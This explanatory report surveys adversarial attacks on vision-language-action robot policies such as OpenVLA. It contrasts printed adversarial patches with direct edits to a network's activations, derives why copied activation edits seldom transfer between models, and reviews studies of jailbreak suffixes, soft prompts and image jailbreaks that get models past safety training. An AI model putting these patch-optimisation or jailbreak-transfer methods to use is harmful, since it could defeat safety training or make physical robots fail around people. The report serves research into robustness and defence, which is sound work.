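# Input attacks and internal-representation attacks on robot policies: how they differ in transfer and effect

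## What do "data space" and "representation space" mean for a robot policy?

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many research groups now build policies from large neural networks already trained on pictures and text from the internet. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, usually for a robot arm.

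An attacker can make a robot policy fail by changing its input, such as the pixels, the wording of the instruction, or an object on the table. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged and alter the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving an image and producing a movement. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call the first a data-space attack and the second a representation-space attack. They argue that data-space attacks can also work on models the attacker has never had access to, while representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models happen to have similar internal representations. Their experiments covered image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, but no robots.

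### One frame through OpenVLA

Much of the research on attacking VLAs uses OpenVLA, an open model from 2024. Its developers started from Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that answers in text when given a picture and a question. They then continued its training, or fine-tuned it, on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Prismatic-7B is therefore OpenVLA's ancestor model.

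Suppose the instruction is "put eggplant into pot" and the camera delivers a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder consists of two image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, which each divide the frame into 256 small squares and compute a list of numbers, or features, for every square. SigLIP's features capture more of the meaning of the scene, while DINOv2's capture more spatial detail. A small network called the projector then maps the joined features into the language model's embedding space, the numerical format in which that model receives words. The result is 256 visual tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how the model joins them to the instruction's tokens in a single sequence. The language-model backbone, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, processes this sequence.

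The last stage is the action head, for which OpenVLA reuses the language model's ordinary word output. For each dimension of movement, the developers split the usual range of values into 256 equal bins, and they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with those bins. To move the arm, the model outputs seven of these tokens, which a lookup converts into seven numbers. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists them: three changes of position, three changes of rotation, and whether the gripper is open or closed. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts a prediction into the next bin barely alters the movement, whereas in image classification the neighbouring class may be a different animal.

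Written as one formula, following Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the whole policy is:

action = head( backbone( [ projector( encoder( image ) ), instruction tokens ] ) )

The arm carries out the command, the camera takes another frame, and the computation starts again, about six times a second on a single high-end graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives one image and the instruction at each step, and nothing from earlier frames. An object that stays in view can therefore disturb every step. Errors also feed back, because a wrong movement changes the arm's position and so the next image. A small, steady bias can ruin a task even if no individual command looks extreme.

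### Other action heads, and policies that predict the scene

Newer policies mostly keep the front of this pipeline and change the back. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant, replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers directly. Others generate movements out of noise. The policy in *π0* (2024) takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and has a separate set of weights for movement, the action expert, attached to a vision-language model. It begins with random numbers in the shape of 50 future actions. The action expert computes a direction v in which to push them, given the observation, and the policy takes a small step that way:

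new actions = current actions + 0.1 × v( current actions, observation )

After ten such steps, the noise has become a usable chunk of movement. This method is called flow matching. Diffusion heads also start from noise and remove it in stages.

An attack on a policy's output has to account for its action head. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of 256 bins per action dimension, and an attack can shift those probabilities. A flow-matching head doesn't produce bin probabilities, so the attacker must rewrite the objective. Features earlier in the network are a more common target across designs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes attacks tied to one action architecture from attacks on features in a shared backbone.

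A world action model (WAM) couples its actions with a prediction of future observations, whereas a VLA produces only actions (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026, *From World Models to World Action Models*). In a cascaded WAM, a video generator predicts the coming frames and a second network works out which movements would lead from each frame to the next, so mistakes in the predicted frames carry over into the movements. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the field has for that reason moved to joint designs, in which one network outputs both frames and actions.

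The distinction between WAMs and VLAs is not always clear. FastWAM, which is used in several of the attack experiments, predicts video only during training, not while controlling a robot (*SelfWAM*, 2026). From the outside, it then behaves much like a VLA. WAMs still take camera pixels as input, so they are open to the same tampering with the scene. WAMs that predict frames or latent futures while running also give an attacker another internal quantity to target.

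### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker has designed to make a network err. The classic form is a faint pattern over the whole image, which *T-VSS* (2026) describes as often too small to notice. Robot researchers more often use an adversarial patch, a visible square of optimised colour that someone could print and leave on the table. The patch changes only the part of the camera image it covers. A universal patch works across many images without adjustment. Attacks on robots more or less require this, since the view changes at every step and the attacker can't reprint the patch mid-task.

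The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists the image, the instruction and the physical surroundings as routes of attack, and all three belong to data space. Attackers may still have good reason to favour the image, because changing the instruction can have little effect on a policy that ignores it. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction in *LIBERO-Plus*, its performance on one set of object-handling tasks hardly changed.

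To make a patch, the attacker typically starts from noise and improves it in small steps using gradients, which measure how changing each pixel's colour would affect a chosen quantity. Computing gradients requires the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the model under attack, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs, or can optimise the patch on a different model (the surrogate) and then use it on the intended one (the victim). Transfer means that the patch works on a victim that was not used in the optimisation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy.

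"Black-box" attacks vary widely in difficulty, because the term describes the victim but not how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles it. Wang and colleagues optimised patches on one fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and tested them on other fine-tuned versions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) assumes an attacker who has a public VLA and attacks models that others have fine-tuned from it. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) allow their attacker no VLA, only the vision-language model that the victim descends from.

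Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any failure, while a targeted attack is meant to cause one particular wrong output. For example, Wang and colleagues tried to force chosen components of the robot's movement to zero. They scored that attack mainly by how often the robot failed its task, which is a loose measure because a robot can fail without producing the output the attacker intended.

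### Where the change goes in, and where the loss sits

Papers on robot attacks often conflate where the attacker makes the change with where the attacker computes the loss used to optimise it.

Gupta and colleagues write a network as a representation map φ followed by a simple readout w, so the output for an input x is w · φ(x). A data-space attack adds a perturbation δ to the input, giving w · φ(x + δ), while a representation-space attack adds δ to the map's output, giving w · (φ(x) + δ). In OpenVLA, φ could be the encoder and projector together. A data-space attack would then alter the input image, and a representation-space attack would alter the 256 visual tokens the projector outputs. A representation-space attack could also target activations deeper in the backbone.

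Data-space attacks also differ in what their loss measures. The loss can measure how far the policy's movement is from the correct one, or how much the patch changes the policy's internal features, regardless of how the arm moves. In both cases, the attacker optimizes the patch to increase that difference.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker changes | Where the loss sits | Access needed to optimise | Access needed to strike |
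|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-guided input attack | Pixels, text or scene | Action output | Weights of the victim or a surrogate policy, or many queries to the victim | Influence over what the victim receives |
| Feature-guided input attack | Pixels, text or scene | Internal features | Weights of the victim or a surrogate, up to the chosen layer | Influence over what the victim receives |
| Representation-space attack | Activations | Either | Usually the weights of the victim or a surrogate | Ability to write into the victim's computation as it runs |

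The last column matters most in practice. An attacker who has a patch needs a printer and a moment near the robot to use it, whichever loss produced the patch, but changing activations requires control of the computer that runs the policy. The fourth column shows that a feature-guided attack never needs the surrogate to produce an action, so Pang and colleagues could use a model with no action head.

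Activation attacks can also produce a wider range of internal states than input attacks can, including some that no photograph would produce. A patch that covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image has roughly 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 adjustable colour values, while the visual tokens of OpenVLA contain about a million numbers. For any given scene, a patch can therefore produce only a small subset of the features that a direct edit could.

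In the robotics literature, "feature-space attack" usually means the middle row of the table, though readers who know the distinction drawn by Gupta and colleagues can easily take it for the bottom row. For example, Lu and colleagues define a patch attack "via VLA feature space", but their attacker changes only a region of the camera image, and the features appear only in the loss. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise write of "representation divergence" in *One Patch, Many Policies* but optimise only the colours of a patch. Their loss uses the last hidden layer of the action expert, one step before the movement itself, so the difference between action-guided and feature-guided attacks is partly how deep in the network the loss is applied.

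Classifying camera images is also complicated. Gupta and colleagues regard text as the true data space of a vision-language model and treat images as closer to a perturbation of its activations, because images reach the language model only through an encoder and a projector. OpenVLA is built this way, and its ancestor belongs to the family of models they tested. For a robot, though, this report counts the camera image as data space, because the policy receives it as input and an attacker can change it without touching the computer. This classification does not imply that image attacks on robots transfer like other data-space attacks, which has to be tested by experiment.

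### LIBERO, success rates and the random-patch control

Most of those experiments run on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built to study how robots keep learning new skills. It has 130 tasks in all. Attack papers normally use four suites of ten:

- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position.
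- Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different object.
- Goal: the objects and layout stay fixed while the goal changes.
- Long: the tasks take longer and have several stages.

The simulator checks a list of conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the trial as a success once they all hold. If time runs out first, the trial is a failure. The task success rate is the share of trials that succeed, so a lower rate under attack means a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task, or 500 per suite. Some papers instead report the failure rate and call it the "attack success rate", which can mislead. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 23.5% with no patch, because it fails that often without being attacked.

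Current policies do well on the unmodified benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% for one recent model. Such high scores are weak evidence that a policy can cope with small changes, even when nobody is attacking it. When Fei and colleagues moved the simulated camera, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the wrist, fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, and a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varied only the hardware and its setup, such as camera mounting, calibration and table height. Pooled success across the tested models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at middle severity and to 50.9% at the highest.

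A patch can disrupt a robot policy even if it hasn't been optimised to do so. It may cover something the robot needs to see, or it may be an object that the training data never contained. To separate these effects from the effect of optimisation, experimenters use a random-patch control, repeating the trials with a patch of unoptimised noise of the same size in the same place.

In an invented example, a policy completes 95% of its trials on a clear table, 60% with an optimised patch on the table, and 62% with a patch of random noise instead. Without the random-noise test, the 35-point fall would make the optimised patch look like a powerful attack. But 33 of those points came from having any patch there, and the optimisation added only two. Even those two may be luck, because with 400 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 62% is about 3.4 points.

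Real results can come close to this. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues placed a patch 25 centimetres wide beneath the object the robot had to handle. FastWAM's success rate dropped from 95.5% to 62.25% when the patch was random noise, and to 48.75% with one of the optimised patches they compared. The noise alone accounts for more than two thirds of the larger drop. Under the same noise, another WAM, LaWAM, fell only from 99% to 92.25%, so each policy needs its own control run.

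The control's effect also depends on where the patch goes. Wang and colleagues chose positions that hid neither objects nor the robot, and a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance from 76.5% to 71.7%. Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random positions in the image, and the same model fell from 68.75% to 48.98%. With a plain grey patch instead, it fell to 48.15%. Grey did as much damage as noise, so the drop probably came from covering part of the view rather than from the noise pattern. The two papers also report different performance for OpenVLA without a patch, so an attack's strength is best judged against the control in its own paper.

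## Why would input attacks transfer when attacks on activations do not?

Gupta and colleagues answer this question with a thought experiment in linear algebra. They take two models that give the same output for every input but represent their intermediate results in different coordinates. An input attack on one model works equally well on the other, but a change to one model's activations usually has almost no effect when copied number for number into the other. The algebra is correct, but how far the result applies to real models depends on how closely they resemble this pair.

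### Two models that always agree

Call the models A and B. Model A is the network from the previous section, a map φ followed by a readout w, where φ(x) and w each hold H numbers:

output of A = w · φ(x)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In a robot policy, the output could be one component of the movement, and φ(x) could be the activations just before it.

Model B holds the same activations in rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation of the H-dimensional space and Q⁻¹ undoes it. (Q may also include a mirror reflection.) B's readout is Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other swaps its rows and columns, so the rotations cancel:

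output of B = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The models are like two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east. Both show the correct distance between any two buildings, but moving three centimetres up the page from the same building leads to a different place on each map.

The cancellation works for every input, including an attacked input x + δ:

- A: w · φ(x + δ)
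- B: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w · φ(x + δ)

The outputs were equal before the attack and are equal after it, so the harm is the same. A representation-space attack adds δ to the activations instead:

- A: w · (φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · δ
- B: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + (Qᵀw) · δ = f(x) + w · Qδ

Here f(x) is the output A and B share without an attack. δ affects B as a rotated version of δ would affect A, and the rotated version may point in a direction that does not help the attacker.

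### How much of the attack survives

Suppose the attacker may add a change of length ε at most. The most damaging choice against A points along the readout, δ = εw/‖w‖, and shifts A's output by ε‖w‖. The same δ shifts B's output by ε(w · Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the transfer ratio:

R = (w · Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy Qw. A ratio of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none, while a negative ratio means that the attack pushes B's output the wrong way.

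Suppose H = 2, w = (1, 0) and φ(x) = (2, 5), and let Q be a quarter turn anticlockwise. A's output is 2. B has activations (5, −2) and readout (0, −1), so its output is also 2. Adding δ = (1, 0) to both models' activations raises A's output to 3, but B's activations become (6, −2) and its output stays at 2. If Q were a 60-degree turn, δ would raise B's output by half as much as A's, and if Q were a half turn, δ would lower B's output by 1. If all angles are equally likely, the copied attack has a one in three chance of keeping at least half its strength in the intended direction.

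Two dimensions are therefore too few to prevent transfer. In H dimensions, a random rotation points the readout in a uniformly random direction, so R is one coordinate of a random unit vector. Its mean is 0 because each direction is as likely as its opposite. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/H, which is the variance of R.

Gupta and colleagues also bound the chance of an unusually large ratio. One can produce a random direction by drawing H independent numbers from a bell curve and dividing them by their combined length. If Z is the first number and S is the sum of the squares of the rest, then |R| reaches a threshold t exactly when Z² is at least S × t²/(1 − t²). A standard bound on the tails of the bell curve, averaged over S, gives a probability of at most 2(1 − t²)^((H−1)/2). Since 1 − t² never exceeds exp(−t²), it follows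 that:

probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

OpenVLA's language-model backbone represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The table shows the results for that width and two smaller ones.

| Dimensions (H) | Average size of R | Chance that R is 0.1 or larger in size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 94% (exact) |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | at most 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.0125 | at most about 3 in a billion |

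As the model's width H grows, the average harm in the table falls only as 1/√H, so quadrupling the width halves it. The chance of passing a fixed threshold falls much faster, at an exponential rate.

The limit on the length of δ also matters. In this linear model, an attacker who could make δ 80 times longer would typically recover the original amount of harm, but would have even odds of pushing the output in the wrong direction. That would ruin a targeted attack. An untargeted attack on a robot might still succeed, since an arm can fail a task by moving too far in either direction.

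### Input transfer is assumed, not discovered

Input attacks transfer perfectly between A and B because the two models compute the same function, so every input produces the same output from both. Models trained separately by different teams don't compute the same function, and the algebra doesn't predict how often an input attack will transfer between them.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied small classifiers of handwritten digits. They wrote each classifier as w · φ(x) plus a constant, but did not assume that any two of them agreed. For each image, they counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of limited size would fool a model. One simple network had 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the 44 fooled the original network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the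 time. Successful attacks thus fill a region with many dimensions, called an adversarial subspace, and the regions of two models can overlap. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. Of the 15 directions that fooled one, about two also fooled the other.

The same researchers measured how far an image has to move before a classifier changes its answer. In an adversarial direction, the average distance to this decision boundary was 1.64 in their units, and the boundaries of two models were 0.32 apart. The gap grew to 0.63 when one model's training included adversarial images as a defence. The attacks moved images by 5 units, enough to cross both boundaries. On this account, input attacks transfer because models trained on the same task have decision boundaries in nearly the same places.

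Tramèr and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for transfer between models with different features. In their example, every image of a 3 is shifted towards the average 7, and every 7 towards the average 3. This shift will fool an accurate model if the model's feature map φ turns it into roughly the corresponding shift between the two digits' average features. Three of their classifiers met this condition, and the shift cut their accuracy from at least 98% to between 39% and 51%. A convolutional network that didn't meet it was still 76% accurate.

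They then constructed a task on which attacks don't transfer. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic classifier can use this clue, but a linear one can't. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but attacks on one didn't work on the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the same two types of classifier. Two models can therefore be trained on the same images and both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness.

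A newer explanation connects these results to the models' internal geometry. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. An attacker can exploit this overlap because changing the representation of one concept also changes others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simple linear network, the best input perturbation depends only on the dot products between these directions. Rotation preserves dot products, so two networks that differ by a rotation have the same best input attacks. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues, but here the networks can also differ in how their concepts overlap.

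To test the explanation, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points on three versions of one classification task. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations across all the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The networks were more than 95% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have predicted which attacks transferred. Two VLAs with equal success rates on LIBERO could also react quite differently to the same patch.

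Text attacks on language models follow a similar pattern. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using prompts meant to bypass safety training. They judged two models similar if the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' activations. When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar, and attacks then transferred more often. But the training also made the models' outputs more alike, so this result is weaker evidence about representations than it looks. The final version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*,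 adds that transfer between the same models also varies with the type of input attack, and that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in cipher.

The similarity measure used by Angell and colleagues ignores rotation, because rotating a whole space leaves every prompt with the same neighbours. It would therefore rate A and B as identical. Input attacks seem to transfer better when two models arrange their concepts in the same shape, but an activation change copied from one model to the other also requires the two shapes to have the same orientation.

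### When a copied activation change would work

Every δ does equal harm in A and B only if w · Qδ = w · δ for all δ. This requires wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means that the rotation leaves the readout unchanged. A particular δ can do equal harm even if the readout changes. For example, with w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1), a quarter turn clockwise changes δ to (1, −1), and the outputs of both models rise by 1 even though B's readout is now (0, 1). But the strongest attack points along w, so it keeps its full effect only if Q leaves w unchanged.

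But an attacker seldom needs the full effect. If the rotation moves the readout by only 20 degrees, R is 0.94 and nearly all the harm carries over. A copied attack keeps more of its effect when the two models have greater geometric alignment, meaning that they encode the same inputs in more similar directions. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model begin with identical coordinates, and Gupta and colleagues found that activation attacks transferred between them. Lu and colleagues rely on a related alignment condition to argue that their patches should transfer between robot policies.

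Some popular measures of similarity can't detect this kind of alignment. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by the similarities among each model's activations for a set of inputs. A rotation changes none of those similarities, so A and B have a perfect CKA of 1 even when R is zero. The cosine between the two models' activations for the same input falls as they rotate apart, so it is more relevant here.

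### Do real models differ by a rotation?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations, for instance because of their starting weights or the order of their training data. Their calculation also treats every rotation as equally likely, though there is no reason to expect this of trained networks.

There is still some reason to use rotations. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that rewriting a network's activations in new coordinates at one layer, and adjusting later layers to compensate, leaves the network's function unchanged. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. In those models, a layer's linear input step can compensate exactly only for rotations and uniform changes of scale. This limits how one model can be rewritten,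 but it doesn't prove that two separately trained models will differ only by a rotation.

To test this, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They fitted a rotation between two models using 6,000 words, then used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words, across 56 pairings of models from different families. Pushing a model towards one word also makes related words more likely. They compared these side effects for the carried-over directions and the receiving model's own directions, and found a correlation of 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 near the end. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted on mismatched words reached zero at most. When they carried directions from language models into the image features of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, a rotation achieved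 88% of the effect of the model's own directions. Between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, a rotation achieved only 20% to 23%, compared with 23% to 27% for the best linear map. A rotation thus captured most of what the best linear map could carry over.

If the map between two models is regular enough for researchers to estimate, an attacker may be able to estimate it too. In the two-model example, the attacker would add Q⁻¹δ to B instead of δ, and the harm would return in full:

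w · Q(Q⁻¹δ) = w · δ

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the general rule for models of different widths. A change in activations is carried from model A to model B by the map from A to B, while a readout is carried by the transpose of the map from B to A. These correspond to Q⁻¹ and Qᵀ above, which are the same matrix if Q is a rotation. In their tests on three language models, transferred readouts kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and directions meant to change behaviour kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairings. Correcting for the map is therefore possible but doesn't always restore the whole effect.

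The quality of an estimated map between models depends heavily on the data used to fit it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved a behaviour-changing direction between language models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. A linear map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and one that also covered the relevant kind of input recovered 102%. A map fitted only on maths problems recovered 2%, while random directions had at most 1% of the effect. An attack on activations can therefore fail to transfer because the attacker has a poor map, rather than because the models have nothing in common.

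Fitting such a map requires running both models on the same inputs and recording their activations, which a black-box attacker can't do. But anyone who can carry out a representation-space attack can change the victim model's activations, and could probably read them too. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues, suggests that misaligned interfaces between a system's modules are a natural defence against transfer. This suggestion is more plausible for an attacker who can only put something in front of the camera than for one who controls the robot's computer.

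## Does the claim hold for classifiers, language models and vision-language models?

The experiments largely support the claim for attacks on activations. When Gupta and colleagues copied activation changes between separately trained image classifiers, or between separately trained language models, the changes seldom worked on the second model. The difficult case is an image given to a vision-language model, which is the case most similar to a robot policy receiving camera input. Gupta and colleagues treat such an image as a representation-space attack and expect it not to transfer, but other groups have built image attacks that do transfer.

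### Ten copies of one classifier

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the standard ResNet18 design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in the random seed used for training, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign them to another class of the attacker's choice. They used one, three, five or seven classifiers as surrogates in the search and tested the perturbation on classifiers outside that set.

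Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on the unseen networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 also succeeded on the surrogates, but their success fell sharply on the unseen networks. Of these, only the layer 1 attacks sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' activations have diverged least there.

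This is expected, given how such networks store information. A convolutional layer keeps its results in numbered channels, and nothing in training determines which channel will respond to fur and which to wheels. Two networks with different starting weights usually arrange their channels differently, so a change copied from channel 12 of one network to channel 12 of the other alters something unrelated. Reordering channels is a special case of the rotation in the two-model example.

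Neither larger perturbations nor more surrogates improved transfer, though larger perturbations did make the attacks stronger on the surrogates. The linear model may explain why. If seven surrogates have nearly perpendicular readouts, an attacker can split the perturbation evenly among them and keep 1/√7, or about 38%, of the full effect on each. The effect on an eighth network is still close to zero because its readout points in another unrelated direction.

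The finding doesn't seem to depend on CIFAR-10 being an easy dataset. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports the same failure for ImageNet classifiers, and ImageNet's photographs are larger and far more varied than CIFAR-10's.

### Soft prompts and text suffixes

The experiments on language models used jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. An attacker who can write to a language model's memory can skip the text and insert a soft prompt, a sequence of embeddings that don't correspond to any words.

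Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 embeddings and put them in front of harmful requests. They tested eight open models, grouped by embedding width (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers) because a soft prompt only fits a model of the same width. Another AI model rated how much harmful help the answers gave. Over five runs per model, the soft prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective on the other models in the group. Their success also varied widely between runs on the models they were designed for, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

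The matching text attack comes from a 2023 result by Zou and colleagues, who optimised a string of ordinary tokens on the open model Vicuna. Appending the string to a request raised the harmfulness score by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. The soft prompts were tested on different models, so the comparison is only rough.

Their own text experiment used 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic family, which includes the model OpenVLA was built on. They optimised a text suffix on two models at a time (the surrogates), using 25 harmful requests, and tested it on the other 14 (the victims) with new requests. A single suffix's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the victim. Transfer appeared stronger when the victim's language model came from the same family as the surrogates', while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

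The researchers gave the models no images, so the vision encoder could hardly have affected the results. In effect, they tested the language models inside the vision-language models, and some of those language models were related to one another. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer, but that transfer between real models is far from the perfect input transfer in the two-model example.

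### Why an image might count as an attack on activations

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried and failed to make image jailbreaks that transfer between models as the text suffixes did. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) used more than 40 open models, mainly from the Prismatic family. They optimised each image to make a model comply with many harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers.

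The team optimised images against 30 models one at a time. Each image worked on its surrogate, the model it was optimised against, but transferred little or not at all to other models, even those that shared the surrogate's vision encoder or language model. The team then optimised single images against eight models at once, using three different sets of eight. Each image jailbroke every model in its set, even on requests left out of the optimisation, but did not jailbreak any model outside the set.

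Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating images as perturbations of the language model's activations. Text arrives as discrete tokens, but each vision-language model uses its own projector to turn an image into continuous vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* adds that the same image perturbation produces perpendicular embedding vectors in different models.

This explanation doesn't follow from the algebra alone. Both models receive the same pixels, so the image is still the input x, and the projector is part of the representation map φ. If two vision-language models computed the same function, an image attack would transfer perfectly even if their projectors were oriented differently, because each language model would compensate for its own projector. The attack can fail to transfer only if the models respond differently to the unusual images an attacker produces.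 Mismatched projectors could cause that difference, but they aren't the only possible cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence that the projector matters. They compared four models that started with the same encoder, language model and random projector weights, but were trained on different amounts of data. An image optimised on one model raised that model's harmfulness score to about 87.5%, but raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training on the same data also weakened transfer. An image optimised on a model after one pass through the data raised the same model's score after three passes from about 30% to about 40%.

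Transfer disappeared when the victim's training had an extra first stage that trained only the projector and kept the language model fixed. This stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the joint training that follows. The team later optimised images on eight models closely related to a victim at once. These images reached nearly the maximum score on the other victims but still failed on the one with two-stage training.

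Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that the attacker has too much freedom. By their rough count, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about 10^100 forms, while one of their images can take about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, an optimiser can exploit the quirks of eight models at once and leave a ninth unaffected. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports universal image jailbreaks that do transfer and attributes earlier failures to overfitting on the surrogate. The soft prompts, with up to about 410,000 adjustable numbers, may have overfitted in the same way.

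Projectors can't explain every failure either. Gupta and colleagues cite poor transfer of image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which turn pictures into discrete tokens instead of passing them through a separate projector. They suggest that these models' internal representations of images are also too different for the jailbreaks to transfer, but they didn't test any such models.

### When aligned models let activation attacks through

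If activation attacks fail to transfer because of misalignment, they should transfer between aligned models. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three different instruction datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to 800. Including the starting model, this gave them 13 models with different weights. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, even between models fine-tuned on different data, and many worked as well on the victim as on the surrogate.

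They measured alignment by running 100 text samples through pairs of models and comparing the activations at the same layer. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sample i, the average cosine similarity is:

average cosine = (1/100) × sum over i of (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

It is 1 if the two models' activations point the same way for every sample, and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. They also used CKA, which compares the similarities among each model's own activations. If the rows of A and B hold the two models' activations, the tables of these similarities are K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, and the score is:

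CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) × Tr(LL) )

Here Tr(KL) is the result of multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding the products.

The average cosine can be 0 even when CKA is 1. Suppose one model represents two samples as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the first pair rotated by a quarter turn. Each sample's vector in one model is perpendicular to its vector in the other, so the average cosine is 0. But the two samples are perpendicular to each other within both models, so the similarity tables are identical and CKA is 1.

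| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Consistently |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | Hardly ever |

Average cosine separates the two groups cleanly, but some independent pairs scored almost as high on CKA as the fine-tuned ones. This could be because CKA is unaffected by rotation, but the high scores may also be partly an artefact. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the usual step of subtracting each model's average activation before building the tables. Without that step, a large average activation can push the score towards 1 even if the samples are arranged quite differently around that average.

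The fine-tuned models also behave much more alike than independent models do, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of aligned activations from that of similar behaviour. In the two-model example, a copied activation change didn't work even though the models behaved identically, which favours alignment as the explanation.

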